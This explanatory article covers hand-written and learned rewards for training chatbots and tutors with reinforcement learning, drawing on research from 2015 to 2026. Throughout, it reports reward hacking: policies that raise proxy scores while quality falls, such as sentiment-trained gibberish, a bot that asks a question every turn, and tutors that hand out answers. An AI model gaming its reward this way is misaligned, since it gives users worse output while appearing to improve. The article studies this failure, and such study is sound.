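# Heuristic rewards in dialogue and story generation

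## What a heuristic reward is and why text generators need one

A heuristic reward is a scoring rule that a developer writes by hand to train a text generator. It stands in for a quality the developer wants but cannot compute, such as coherence or interest. For example, a chatbot might lose a point each time it repeats itself or gain one for asking a question. Training then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies more often. The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards for them. Since about 2016, researchers have applied it to chatbots, programs that tell stories about photographs, and systems that plan and write fiction.

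Text generators need such scores because of how they are trained. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Its developers train it on a large body of human writing, adjusting it until it gives high probability to the words people wrote. A model trained this way reproduces what is common, which in conversation is often dull.

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a chatbot on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and looked at the replies it rated most probable. For "How old are you?" the top reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79 (closer to zero means more probable). "Twenty-five" was far down the list, at −1.64. The chatbot also ranked "I don't know" first when asked its name or what it was doing.

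The phrase "I don't know" fits almost any question and occurred in 0.45% of the training sentences, a high rate for a single phrase. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) adds that dull replies resemble one another while interesting replies all differ, so interesting replies split their probability among many wordings. Suppose that 95 people in 100 answer a question about age with a number, naming fifty different ages equally often, and the other five say they don't know. Each age then has a probability of 0.019, and "I don't know" has 0.05. A program that searches for the most probable reply will choose "I don't know", although only five people in 100 said it. The program has already estimated every probability correctly, so more data of the same kind would not help.

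Banning the phrase "I don't know" would not solve the problem either. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) observe in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* that it is often a reasonable remark. A chatbot that says it at every turn is still a poor conversational partner, but this is a fault of the conversation as a whole, which next-word training never evaluates.

### Training on a score

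Reinforcement learning allows a developer to train on a score for the whole text instead. In its vocabulary the text generator is a policy, i.e., a rule that gives each possible next word or reply a probability, and the number that a generated text receives is its reward. The usual training method for text is the policy gradient. The policy draws a reply at random according to its current probabilities, and a scoring program gives that reply a number. The training program then shifts the policy's parameters a little in the direction that makes the same reply more probable, by an amount proportional to the score. For a prompt x, a reply y and parameters θ,

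change in θ ∝ (r(x,y) − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the reply, r(x,y) is the reward, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which the logarithm of that probability rises fastest. The baseline b is typically an estimate of the average reward. Subtracting it means that replies with below-average scores become less probable, and it also makes the updates less erratic. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, used a second network to estimate it.

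The reward enters this formula only as a multiplier, so the training program has to differentiate the policy's log-probability, which is always possible, but does not have to differentiate the reward. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) could therefore train directly on BLEU and ROUGE in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. These two scores measure word overlap between a generated text and a human-written one, and ordinary training by differentiation cannot use them because they jump when a word changes. A policy gradient can also use a spelling rule or a rating that a user typed in.

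Reinforcement learning needs a reasonable starting policy because the update can only reinforce text that the policy produces. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word texts, and a policy that began by choosing words at random would almost never produce one worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues therefore started from a model already trained to predict the next word, and later work on text has generally done the same.

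### Substitutes for the intended quality

If a training method accepts any number as a reward, the hard part is choosing the right one. Readers can tell whether a story interests them, but nobody has a formula for interest, which depends on what came earlier in the story, what the reader expected and who the reader is.

Asking people to score every text is too slow and expensive. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the policy generated 2 million texts in a training run, while the largest set of human judgments collected for any task numbered about 60,000. People also disagree about which text is best. When asked to pick the most positive and happy of four continuations, two hired labellers made the same choice 38% of the time and two of the researchers did so 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Readers would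 probably disagree at least as much about which text is most interesting.

Developers therefore train on substitutes. The simplest is a heuristic reward in the strict sense, a formula or rule written by hand. Li, Monroe and colleagues described theirs as "simple heuristic approximations" to the marks of a good conversation, and one of them lowers the reward for a turn that is likely to draw a dull reply. Such formulas suit fields that already have explicit rules. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) trained a melody generator on rules from music theory, such as staying in key, starting on the tonic note and not repeating a note too often. Few maxims about storytelling translate into something a program can count.

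Another substitute is a signal from users, such as a rating or how long they keep chatting. This signal comes from the people the text is supposed to please, but it is ambiguous, since a user may keep typing because they enjoy the conversation or because the last answer made no sense.

A developer can also collect human choices between texts and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. Ziegler and colleagues did this for tasks where they considered programmatic rewards "poor proxies for our true goals". A reward model can learn preferences that its developers could not have put into words, but nobody can read it to see what it leaves out, as they could with a formula. A large language model that grades text according to written instructions, usually called an LLM judge, falls somewhere between a formula and a reward model, because the developer writes the criteria by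 hand and the model decides how they apply.

### How a proxy loses its link with quality

All of these substitutes are proxies, measurable quantities that take the place of the intended quality. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) states explicitly that reward models are proxies too, even though they come from human judgments. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward while the intended quality stays the same or falls. This requires no cunning from the policy, because the training update makes high-scoring texts more probable whatever the reason for the high score.

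Zhang and colleagues produced evidence that checking a proxy against human judgment beforehand can mislead. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 machine-generated sentences, chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities under the language model. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58, then fell. For a prompt about a telephone menu, a continuation with a log-probability of −229 was a jumble of broken names, one at −86 was ordinary prose, and one at −23 repeated the prompt.

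Sentences beyond the turning point made up less than 0.5% of what the model ordinarily produced. A developer who tested probability as a measure of quality on ordinary samples would have found that it worked and would rarely have seen it fail. But a procedure that maximises probability produces the sentences for which it fails. The experiment involved only rating sentences, not reinforcement learning, but it shows why a correlation measured before training is weak evidence about texts that become common only through training.

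In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. They call a score a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys among human drivers, so average speed seems a reasonable reward for a few self-driving cars that regulate the flow. Cars trained on this reward blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely and raised the average speed but left drivers stuck on the ramps. The definition covers both hand-written and learned proxies, but it is narrower than common usage, in which a policy that raises its score without changing quality has also hacked its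 reward.

A hand-written score can fail even when it is only used to choose among candidate replies, before any model is trained on it. To avoid "I don't know", Li, Galley and colleagues ranked candidates by log p(reply | message) − λ log p(reply), where the second term penalises replies that are probable whatever the message was. That term penalises generic replies and fluent language in general, but not ungrammatical sentences. The first term should in theory have kept ungrammatical sentences out as long as λ stayed below 1, but the system tended to select them, and the researchers had to limit the penalty to the first few words of each reply.

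A score that omits something important can rank a worse result above a better one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot whose owner values the cleaning of three rooms equally. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen, the score never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. If only the attic earns a point, the robot scores more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Roughly, an omission is harmless as long as everything omitted matters less, taken together, than any single thing included. Text rewards rarely come close to meeting this standard. For example, a bonus for questions omits grammar, relevance and truth, each of which matters more to a reader than whether the text contains a question.

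Skalse and colleagues also prove that if a policy may assign any probabilities to its actions, the only proxies that can never mislead are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rank all policies equally. A proxy fails this test if it ranks even one pair of policies wrongly, a standard the researchers call conservative. Training does not explore every possible policy, so a flawed proxy may still be useful if training is stopped or constrained before it reaches policies that the proxy ranks wrongly.

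### The KL penalty

The usual restraint is a penalty for moving away from ordinary language. Korbak and colleagues point out that without one, the best policy under a fixed reward puts all of its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or shares it among several if they tie. This would happen even with a perfect reward, so a chatbot would give the same best reply every time.

To prevent this, developers keep a copy of the generator as it was before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and write ρ(y|x) for the probability it gives to a reply. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policy on the modified reward

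R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

The deduction is zero for a reply that is as probable as it was before training. It is 2.3β for a reply that has become ten times as probable, while a reply that has become less probable gets a small bonus. The average of the logarithm over the policy's replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model, hence the name KL penalty. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues also needed the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only the style of a continuation.

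The best policy under this modified reward has a simple form. If one reply had a higher R than another, the policy could do better by moving some probability towards it, which would in turn increase the deduction for that reply. The process comes to rest when R is the same for every reply. Setting R equal to a constant and solving for π gives

π*(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

where the symbol ∝ means that one divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The policy starts from the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, the same objective serves for rewards from human preferences and for rewards from automatic checks of correctness. The mathematics is indifferent to where r comes from, so it applies to a hand-written rule as well.

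Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to show interest in the user, so the chatbot gets one point for every question mark. A user tells it about a weekend away and asks how its own was, and it has only three possible replies. "It was fine." has a reference probability of 0.70 and a reward of 0. "Quiet. Where did you stay?", the kind of reply the developer had in mind, has a probability of 0.29 and a reward of 1. "What? What? What? What? What?" has a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 5.

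At β = 1 the three weights are 0.70 × 1 = 0.70, 0.29 × e ≈ 0.79 and 0.01 × e⁵ ≈ 1.48. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.97, gives the third row below.

| Policy | "It was fine." | "Quiet. Where did you stay?" | "What? What? …" | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| β = 2 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 2.76 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.95 |

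With a fairly strong penalty, training makes the useful reply more frequent, and the nonsense stays below one reply in ten. As β falls, the useful reply drops back to its original frequency and then nearly disappears. The average reward rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only that column would see steady progress. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that as β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring replies among those to which the reference model gives nonzero probability. Similar nonsense has appeared in real training. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy towards positive sentiment without the penalty, it produced almost the same gibberish after every prompt, and the sentiment classifier rated this 99.97% positive.

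No value of β is safe in general. Only the ratio r/β appears in the formula, so awarding two points per question mark instead of one has the same effect as halving β, and the developer can choose any number of points for a hand-written rule. The protection also depends on the reference model. If that model gave the nonsense a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the trained policy would produce it about 1% of the time at β = 1, rather than half the time.

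Laidlaw and colleagues argue for a different penalty, the χ² divergence, which rises much more steeply for texts to which the reference model assigns very low probability. In their test on a language model, training with this penalty reached a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 with the KL penalty, 9.16 without any penalty, and 16.37 for the starting model. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, and the "true" reward was itself a larger reward model, so the test is much stronger evidence for using a penalty than for preferring one of the two.

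Neither kind changes what the score rewards. In the example, the useful reply is 29 times as likely as the nonsense under the reference model. Training under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of the nonsense against the useful reply by exp(4/β), which is greater than 1 for every β. A stronger penalty brings this factor closer to 1 but never below it. The developer has to change the rule to stop training from increasing these odds. If a reply can get at most one point, however many question marks it contains, the two replies keep their ratio of 29 to 1 even when the penalty is very weak.

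## Three hand-written rewards for dialogue

A chatbot that tends to give dull replies does even worse when it talks to a copy of itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li et al., 2016) includes a sample in which one copy asks where the other is going, the other replies that it is going to the restroom, and from then on both repeat "See you later". Each "See you later" is an acceptable answer to the one before it, so training on single replies doesn't stop the loop.

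Li and colleagues wanted longer conversations, so they wrote three scores that reward a turn for being easy to answer, adding something new and making sense as a reply. Their chatbot was a recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time and condenses it into a list of numbers called a vector. It was small by today's standards and took only the last two turns as input. Large language models have since replaced such networks, so the results are now of historical interest, though some of the faults still occur.

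### The formulas

Li and colleagues count a turn as easy to answer if it is unlikely to draw a dull reply. They listed eight dull phrases, among them "I have no idea" and "I don't know what you are talking about", and computed how probable each one was as the next turn. For a turn y and dull phrases s, the score is

r₁ = −(1/8) · Σₛ log p(s|y) / length(s)

Long phrases have lower probabilities than short ones because they contain more words, and dividing by the length corrects for this. A score of 2 means that the words of the dull phrases have a geometric mean probability of about 0.14, and a score of 4 means about 0.02.

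The probability p comes from the original next-word model, which stays fixed while the policy changes. If p came from the policy, training could raise the score by making the eight phrases improbable after every turn, good or bad. The eight phrases do not cover every dull reply, but Li and colleagues argued that the network gives similar replies similar vectors, so a turn that makes the listed phrases less likely should also make other dull replies less likely.

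The score for new information, which they call information flow, compares the vectors h and h′ of two successive turns by the same speaker:

r₂ = −log cos(h, h′)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An exact repetition therefore scores 0, a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.105 and a cosine of 0.3 scores 1.204. The formula is undefined when the cosine is zero or negative, and the score grows without limit as a positive cosine approaches zero. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) gives the term as −log sigmoid(cos), where the sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. This version is defined for every cosine and ranges only from 0.31 to 1.31.

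Semantic coherence is there to catch turns that do well on the other two scores but are ungrammatical or off the point. It adds two log-probabilities:

r₃ = log p(y|x) / length(y) + log p_back(m|y) / length(m)

Here x is the last two turns, m is the later of the two, and y is the reply to m. The first term is high if the reply is probable given the conversation. The second comes from another network, which Li and colleagues trained with messages and replies swapped to estimate how probable the message is given the reply. Someone who hears only "Twenty-five" can guess that the question was about age, but "I don't know" could answer almost any question.

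This backward term is closely related to the penalty on generic replies that Li and colleagues had used in 2015, when they ranked candidates by log p(reply | message) − λ log p(reply). By Bayes' theorem,

log p(reply) = log p(reply | message) + log p(message) − log p(message | reply)

Substituting this into the ranking formula gives

(1 − λ) log p(reply | message) + λ log p(message | reply) − λ log p(message)

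The last term is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking. It is therefore equivalent to penalise replies that are probable regardless of the message or to reward replies from which one could guess the message. At λ = ½ both directions count equally, as they do in r₃. A chatbot that selects its replies this way is called a mutual-information model because these formulas derive from the mutual information between message and reply.

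The complete reward for a turn is a weighted sum:

r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

Suppose the chatbot is choosing between two replies. Reply A fits the conversation well, but it resembles the speaker's previous turn and invites a dull answer. Reply B is livelier but fits less well. The last row shows what happens if B fits even worse.

| Reply | Ease of answering | Information flow | Coherence | Reward |
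|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.105 | −3 | −0.97 |
| B | 4 | 1.204 | −4 | −0.70 |
| B, less coherent | 4 | 1.204 | −5 | −1.20 |

Reply B wins at a coherence of −4, loses at −5, and breaks even at about −4.55. All the rewards are negative because the logarithm of a probability is negative, but only the differences between replies matter.

The weights determine how much a gain in one quality can offset a loss in another. Halving the probability of every word in the dull phrases makes up for a reply whose own words are each about 30% less probable. Information flow can offset much larger losses. A turn whose vector has a cosine of 0.01 with the speaker's previous turn scores 4.6, while an exact repetition scores 0, and this difference outweighs a loss of 2.3 in coherence. In the survey's version, the information flow score can vary by at most 1, so it can never outweigh a loss of more than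 0.5 in coherence.

Li and colleagues did not use a KL penalty. Like a KL penalty, the first half of r₃ lowers the reward for turns that were improbable under the original model, but it lacks the penalty's term that favours spreading probability over many replies.

### Training on simulated conversations

A developer has to see the turns that follow to tell whether a chatbot's turn keeps a conversation going. Li and colleagues produced those turns by having two copies of the chatbot talk to each other.

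They started from a next-word model trained on about 80 million pairs of subtitle lines. Its replies were often dull, so simulated conversations between two such models would have produced little worth reinforcing. They therefore first trained the model on the mutual-information score alone. During this stage, it learned the opening words of each reply by imitating human text and the rest by reinforcement. They gradually shortened the imitated part to nothing.

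The training program then simulated conversations between the two copies. It gave the first copy a line from the subtitles, the first copy replied, the second answered that reply, and so on. Each turn received the three-part reward, and the policy-gradient update credited every turn with the total for the whole conversation. A turn with a modest score could therefore become more probable if high-scoring turns followed it.

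Li and colleagues started with simulations of two turns and gradually increased the length to five. This kind of schedule, from easier cases to harder ones, is called a curriculum. They stopped at five turns because of the computation required. The program generated five candidate replies at each step, so there were already 3,125 possible five-turn conversations.

They also selected the opening lines. An opening such as "why?" gives the other speaker little to respond to, so out of 10 million lines they kept the 0.8 million that were least likely to draw the reply "I don't know what you are talking about". The system was therefore trained on openings that already did well on a version of the first score.

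### Better conversations, similar replies

In an automatic test with 1,000 opening messages, conversations between two copies of the same model lasted an average of 4.48 turns for the trained model, 3.40 for the mutual-information model, and 2.68 for the ordinary next-word model.

This test is partly circular. Li and colleagues ended a conversation when a speaker used one of eight dull phrases or when two successive turns by the same speaker shared more than 80% of their words. The reward had already trained the model to avoid provoking dull phrases and repeating itself, so one would expect longer conversations even if they were no better to read. Phrase matching also misses paraphrases. In their 2015 work, Li and colleagues found that a standard method for diversifying candidate replies varied the wording but not the meaning, as with "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue".

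Tests with human judges do not have this fault. Three crowdworkers compared each pair of texts, one from the trained model and one from the mutual-information model of 2015. The tests used 500 pairs of single replies for each of two questions, and 200 pairs of five-turn conversations.

| Question to the judges | Trained model preferred | Mutual-information model preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
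| Which single reply is better? | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which single reply is easier to answer? | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Which whole conversation is better? | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The result for ease of answering is good evidence that the first score worked as intended, because the judges decided what was easy to answer without a list of phrases to check. The large difference between the first and last rows suggests that the training mainly changed how turns fit together.

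The judges compared complete systems, so the table doesn't show how much each of the three scores contributed. The conversations were also between two copies of the same model, so the 72% reflects how the dialogues read to an onlooker. A person talking to the chatbot might have rated it differently.

### Questions, drift and longer loops

The trained model tended to end its turns with a question. Of the nine sample replies that Li and colleagues printed from each system, four of the trained model's end with a question, compared with one of the mutual-information model's. When asked its age, the trained model replied "I'm 16, why are you asking?" When asked for its full name, it replied "What's yours?" None of the three formulas includes a term for questions. Li and colleagues took the questions as a sign that the model was handing the conversation over to the user. The first reply does this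 while also answering, but the second doesn't answer, and a chatbot that often avoided questions would be tiresome to talk to.

The model also sometimes moved to a less relevant topic. Li and colleagues attributed this to a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition. The worked example shows the same trade-off, as reply B scores higher overall than reply A even though it is less coherent, because changing the subject raises its information-flow score.

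The clearest failure was a new kind of loop. In Li and colleagues' sample, one speaker says his name is Daniel, and the other asks how old he is. The first says he is twelve and asks the second speaker's name. The second says he is also called Daniel, and the first asks how old he is. The second says he is twelve too and asks the first speaker's name, which starts the conversation again.

Neither speaker ever repeats his previous turn, so information flow, which compares only successive turns by the same speaker, does not penalise the loop. Every reply also fits the message before it, so the coherence score penalises it little. The network's input covers only two turns, so a question is no longer in the input when it is repeated. The length test does not detect the loop either, so this conversation would have run to the limit, which Li and colleagues had set at just under eight turns, and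 counted as a success.

Large language models can take in much more of a conversation, but they still repeat themselves. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports that many conversations between two such models became repetitive after a number of steps, and both models then kept producing similar text. It suggests training with penalties for repetition, which Li and colleagues had tried nine years earlier.

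More elaborate patterns also occur. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The debates began alike, but each model drifted towards its own style, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping also cite a report by Anthropic, Claude's developer, on conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. In about 90% or more of these, the copies moved from philosophy to expressions of gratitude and then to symbols and a tiny vocabulary. A check on successive turns would probably have caught the final stage, but not the drift that led to it.

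### A learned alternative

Li and colleagues acknowledged that a manually defined reward like theirs "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation", and said that ideally the system would receive its rewards from people.

A year later, the same lead author tried a learned reward instead. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell human replies from machine replies. The chatbot's reward was the discriminator's estimated probability that a reply was human. This reward isn't defined by any particular quality of a good conversation, so in principle it covers every way human and machine replies differ.

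Judges preferred the new chatbot to a mutual-information model by 62% to 18% on single replies and by 72% to 10% on three-turn conversations. The earlier system, trained on the hand-written reward, had almost the same result on conversations but won by only 40% to 36% on single replies. This comparison is rough because judges never compared the two trained systems directly and the conversations differed in length. The larger gain on single replies does fit what each reward measures, since the discriminator evaluates every aspect of a reply, while two of the three hand-written scores concern its relation to other turns.

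Training on the learned reward alone became unstable within hours, so the researchers had to mix in ordinary imitation of human replies. They also kept several hand-written rules, which removed training examples with very short replies, gave less weight to examples with dull ones, and penalised words that the chatbot had already used in a reply.

The discriminator's output is also only a proxy for reply quality. In a separate test, a network of the same kind classified replies sampled at random from an ordinary next-word model as human 37% of the time, although some of the sampled replies were incoherent, irrelevant or ungrammatical. The rate was 8% to 10% for chatbots trained against a discriminator.

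### Coverage without coherence

A later system shows more directly what happens when a reward leaves out one of two necessary qualities. In *Learning as Conversation*, Cai, Wan and colleagues (2022) built a teacher chatbot that conveys the content of a passage to someone who has not read it. Pretrained transformer models had by then replaced small recurrent networks, but the training method was much the same. Only the teacher had the passage. It talked to a simulated student and received a reward for each turn.

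Cai and colleagues wanted the teacher to be informative and to respond to what the student said. Their coverage reward for a turn U, given a passage P and the conversation so far H, was

R_cov = ROUGE-1(P, H + U) − ROUGE-1(P, H)

ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, so the reward is how much a turn increases the word overlap between the conversation and the passage. Repeating an earlier turn gets no reward. The coherence reward comes from a classifier that was trained on real dialogues, with the actual next reply labeled coherent and replies from later in the same dialogue labeled incoherent.

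They compared the teacher before reinforcement learning with versions trained on coverage, on coherence and on a weighted mixture of the two. For the human ratings, 24 people talked to all four versions, without knowing which was which, about passages from Wikipedia, news articles and abstracts of research papers. These are the results for news articles:

| Training reward | ROUGE-1 overlap with passage | Coherence, by classifier (0–1) | Coherence, by people (1–3) | Overall quality, by people (0–3) |
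|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 0.521 | 2.28 | 1.87 |
| Coverage | 81.5 | 0.253 | 2.14 | 2.37 |
| Coherence | 30.5 | 0.845 | 2.40 | 1.93 |
| Both | 65.8 | 0.604 | 2.57 | 2.53 |

The teacher trained on coverage alone copied sentences from the passage, and its replies depended little on what the user said. When a user asked what the Concorde airliner was famous for, it replied with the dates of the plane's first flight and years in service. On news articles, its turns were more than twice as long as before training. The classifier's coherence score fell on all three kinds of passage. Human coherence ratings fell on Wikipedia and news passages but rose slightly on paper abstracts, from 1.58 to 1.73.

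Although the coverage reward made this teacher less coherent, people gave it a higher overall rating than the untrained one on all three kinds of passage. The scoring rules help explain this, because raters deducted a point for uninformative conversations, and the copied sentences were informative. After talking with this teacher about a news article, users could fill in a missing name or other key term in 59% of sentences from the article, compared with 28% after talking with the untrained teacher.

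Training on the coherence reward alone also caused problems. The resulting teacher rephrased the passage so freely that it sometimes misstated the content, telling a user that Concorde was "famous for the speed of sound at Mach 2.04". Its conversations about news articles scored 0.845 on the coherence classifier, against 0.604 for the teacher trained on both rewards, but people found its conversations less coherent. The higher score is weak evidence of quality because the same classifier had supplied the reward. People gave the teacher trained on both rewards the best overall rating on all three kinds of passage.

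Tutors built on large language models have a similar problem. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a tutor whose reward depended on whether a simulated student could solve a problem after the lesson. With no penalty for giving away the answer, the tutor told the student the answer. A larger penalty made this less common, but the student then solved fewer problems.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried to remove the tutor's incentive to give away the answer by changing the test. Their simulated student had to solve a new version of the problem and could refer only to its own side of the conversation, so an answer from the tutor no longer helped. The tutor still gave the solution in 61% of conversations. The new test did not penalize this, so nothing in training discouraged it.

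Adding two pass-or-fail rules, one against factual errors and one against giving away the solution, reduced the figure to 31%. The student's measured improvement barely changed (0.25 with the rules and 0.23 without). Macina and colleagues ran each version only once, and no human students took part. Their largest tutor also stopped asking students to work independently, because that practice helps over several problems and each training conversation ended after one.

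## Users' reactions and conversation measures as rewards for chatbots

Li and colleagues thought that a chatbot's rewards should ideally come from people. Most people don't want to rate every reply in a casual chat, but they still react by laughing, writing more or leaving. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried using these reactions as rewards in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They trained chatbots on records of people talking to earlier chatbots, and scored each reply partly by how the user responded and partly by properties of the reply itself, such as whether it contained a question.

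Their reference model was a recurrent network with about 95 million parameters. One part processed the words of each message, and another, updated only once per turn, kept track of the conversation. They trained it on 109,000 conversations from a Reddit forum for casual chat.

### What the program counted

Most of the rewards came from psychological research on what makes people get on with each other.

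| Reward | What the program computed | Why it might indicate a good conversation |
|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | How positive the user's message was, according to a classifier | Emotion helps people feel understood |
| Laughter | How often "ha" occurred in the user's message | Laughing together builds solidarity |
| Words typed | Number of words in the user's message | Engaged users write more |
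| Conversation length | Number of turns before the user left | Engaged users stay longer |
| Semantic similarity | Cosine between the vectors of the user's message and the bot's reply | Good listeners paraphrase, and people who get on match each other's style |
| Questions | Half a point for a question word and half for a question mark | Asking questions is part of active listening |

The sentiment classifier had learned from Twitter posts to predict which of 64 emojis went with a text. The researchers gave each emoji a weight, positive for cheerful ones and negative for sad or angry ones, and added up the weighted probabilities. They also tried rewarding conversations in which the user's mood improved.

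Sentiment, laughter, typed words and further turns all come from the user, so the bot can only influence them. When the reward is for asking questions, the bot gets it in full just by asking one, whether or not the user wants to answer. Jaques and colleagues listed similarity among the user's signals, but a bot can raise it alone by echoing what the user has just written.

### Learning from recorded chats

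*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that training a bot on live users is tedious because the bot talks mostly nonsense at first. Users may also teach it to be abusive. Jaques and colleagues therefore trained their bots on a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges, a method called offline reinforcement learning, and let new people talk to the bots only afterwards.

A policy gradient needs fresh replies from the policy, and a fixed record contains no reactions to those. The researchers used Q-learning instead, which estimates how much reward will follow each possible next word. If s is the conversation so far and a is the next word, the estimate should satisfy

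Q(s,a) = r + γ · max Q(s′,a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the conversation with the word added, and the maximum is over all words a′ that could come next. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less.

Taking the maximum can make values too high when the data are fixed. Suppose three words could come next. Two of them occur often in the data, and the network correctly estimates their values as 1.0 and 1.2. The third never occurs in this position, and the network's estimate for it is 3.0. With γ = 0.5 and no immediate reward, the word before them gets a value of 1.5 instead of 0.6, and the error then passes to the word before that. In live training, the bot would soon try the third word, users would react badly, and the estimate would fall, but fixed data can't provide that correction. The bot's vocabulary had 20,000 words, so at almost every step some estimate was likely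 to be too high.

Jaques and colleagues used two remedies. First, they computed each estimate several times with random parts of the network switched off and kept the lowest result. Because the results vary most where data are scarce, this lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar words most. Second, they applied a KL penalty to each word to keep the bot close to the reference model. They tested the penalty with ordinary Q-learning and with Ψ-learning, which replaces the maximum with a smooth function of all the estimates.

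### A bot that only asked questions

Ninety people chatted with the bots and rated each one from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so a bot's total could range from 5 to 35.

The bot trained without a KL penalty asked a question at every turn and made every reply the maximum length. The questions made little sense; one was "where did you say to me?" The developers had trained this bot on a combination of rewards, but the reward for asking questions was the easiest to collect because it did not depend on the user. That reward doesn't explain the long replies, since a short question earns as much as a long one. Inflated value estimates may be responsible, because a policy that overestimates the value of the next word will keep adding words.

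A year later, the group repeated the experiment in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), using 45,179 exchanges, a slightly simpler reference model, a revised set of rewards and 80 new raters. They also published the 2019 rating of the reference model, which the original paper had left out. All the trained bots in the table below learned from a combined reward. "Reactions" is the average score for the users' responses, in standard deviations above or below the mean.

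| Bot | Total rating, 2019 | Reactions, 2019 | Total rating, 2020 | Reactions, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 18.59 | −0.05 | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| No KL penalty | 11.91 | 0.00 | 8.70 | 0.01 |
| No KL penalty, lowest of several estimates | 11.07 | 0.03 | 9.38 | −0.12 |
| KL penalty, Q-learning | 13.98 | 0.01 | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| KL penalty, Ψ-learning | 14.67 | 0.03 | 11.30 | 0.25 |

The KL penalty clearly helped. In 2019 it raised the total from 11.91 to as much as 14.67. The true gain was probably larger, because the five ratings that make up the 11.91 add up to only 10.92. Keeping the lowest of several estimates made little difference without the penalty. The 95% error ranges on the totals are about ±1 to ±2 points, so neither experiment shows which of the two KL variants is better.

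A bot that stayed close to the reference model in another way did less well. It drew candidate words from the reference model and chose the one with the highest estimated value. Its total was 10.58 in 2019 and 10.17 in 2020, with a fluency rating below 2 both times. Jaques and colleagues explain that nothing kept the value estimates in line with ordinary language, so the bot often chose the wrong candidate. The KL penalty, by contrast, enters the estimates directly.

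### Better reactions and lower ratings

Even with a KL penalty, training made the bots worse. The best trained bot's total was about four points below the reference model's in both years, well outside the margin of error. Yet the bots trained with the penalty drew more positive reactions than the reference model. In 2019 the difference was tiny, at most 0.08 standard deviations, and the researchers gave no error range for it. In 2020 it was as high as 0.29 standard deviations.

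The bot that drew the best reactions was not always the one people rated highest. In 2019, the Q-learning variant drew the best reactions in the ten best conversations, but people rated the Ψ-learning variant higher. This finding depended on those ten conversations, because the Ψ-learning variant also had the better average reactions. The evidence from 2020 is better. The Ψ-learning variant drew much more positive reactions on average than the Q-learning variant (0.25 against 0.10), but its rating was 0.9 points lower. That difference in ratings is within the margin of error, so one can say only that the better reactions did not bring a better rating.

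The gap is clearer in a 2020 bot that was rewarded only for the positive sentiment of its own replies. Of the eight bots trained on a single reward, it drew the most positive reactions but got the lowest rating, 12.05. People rated its diversity at 1.88, compared with 4.05 for the reference model.

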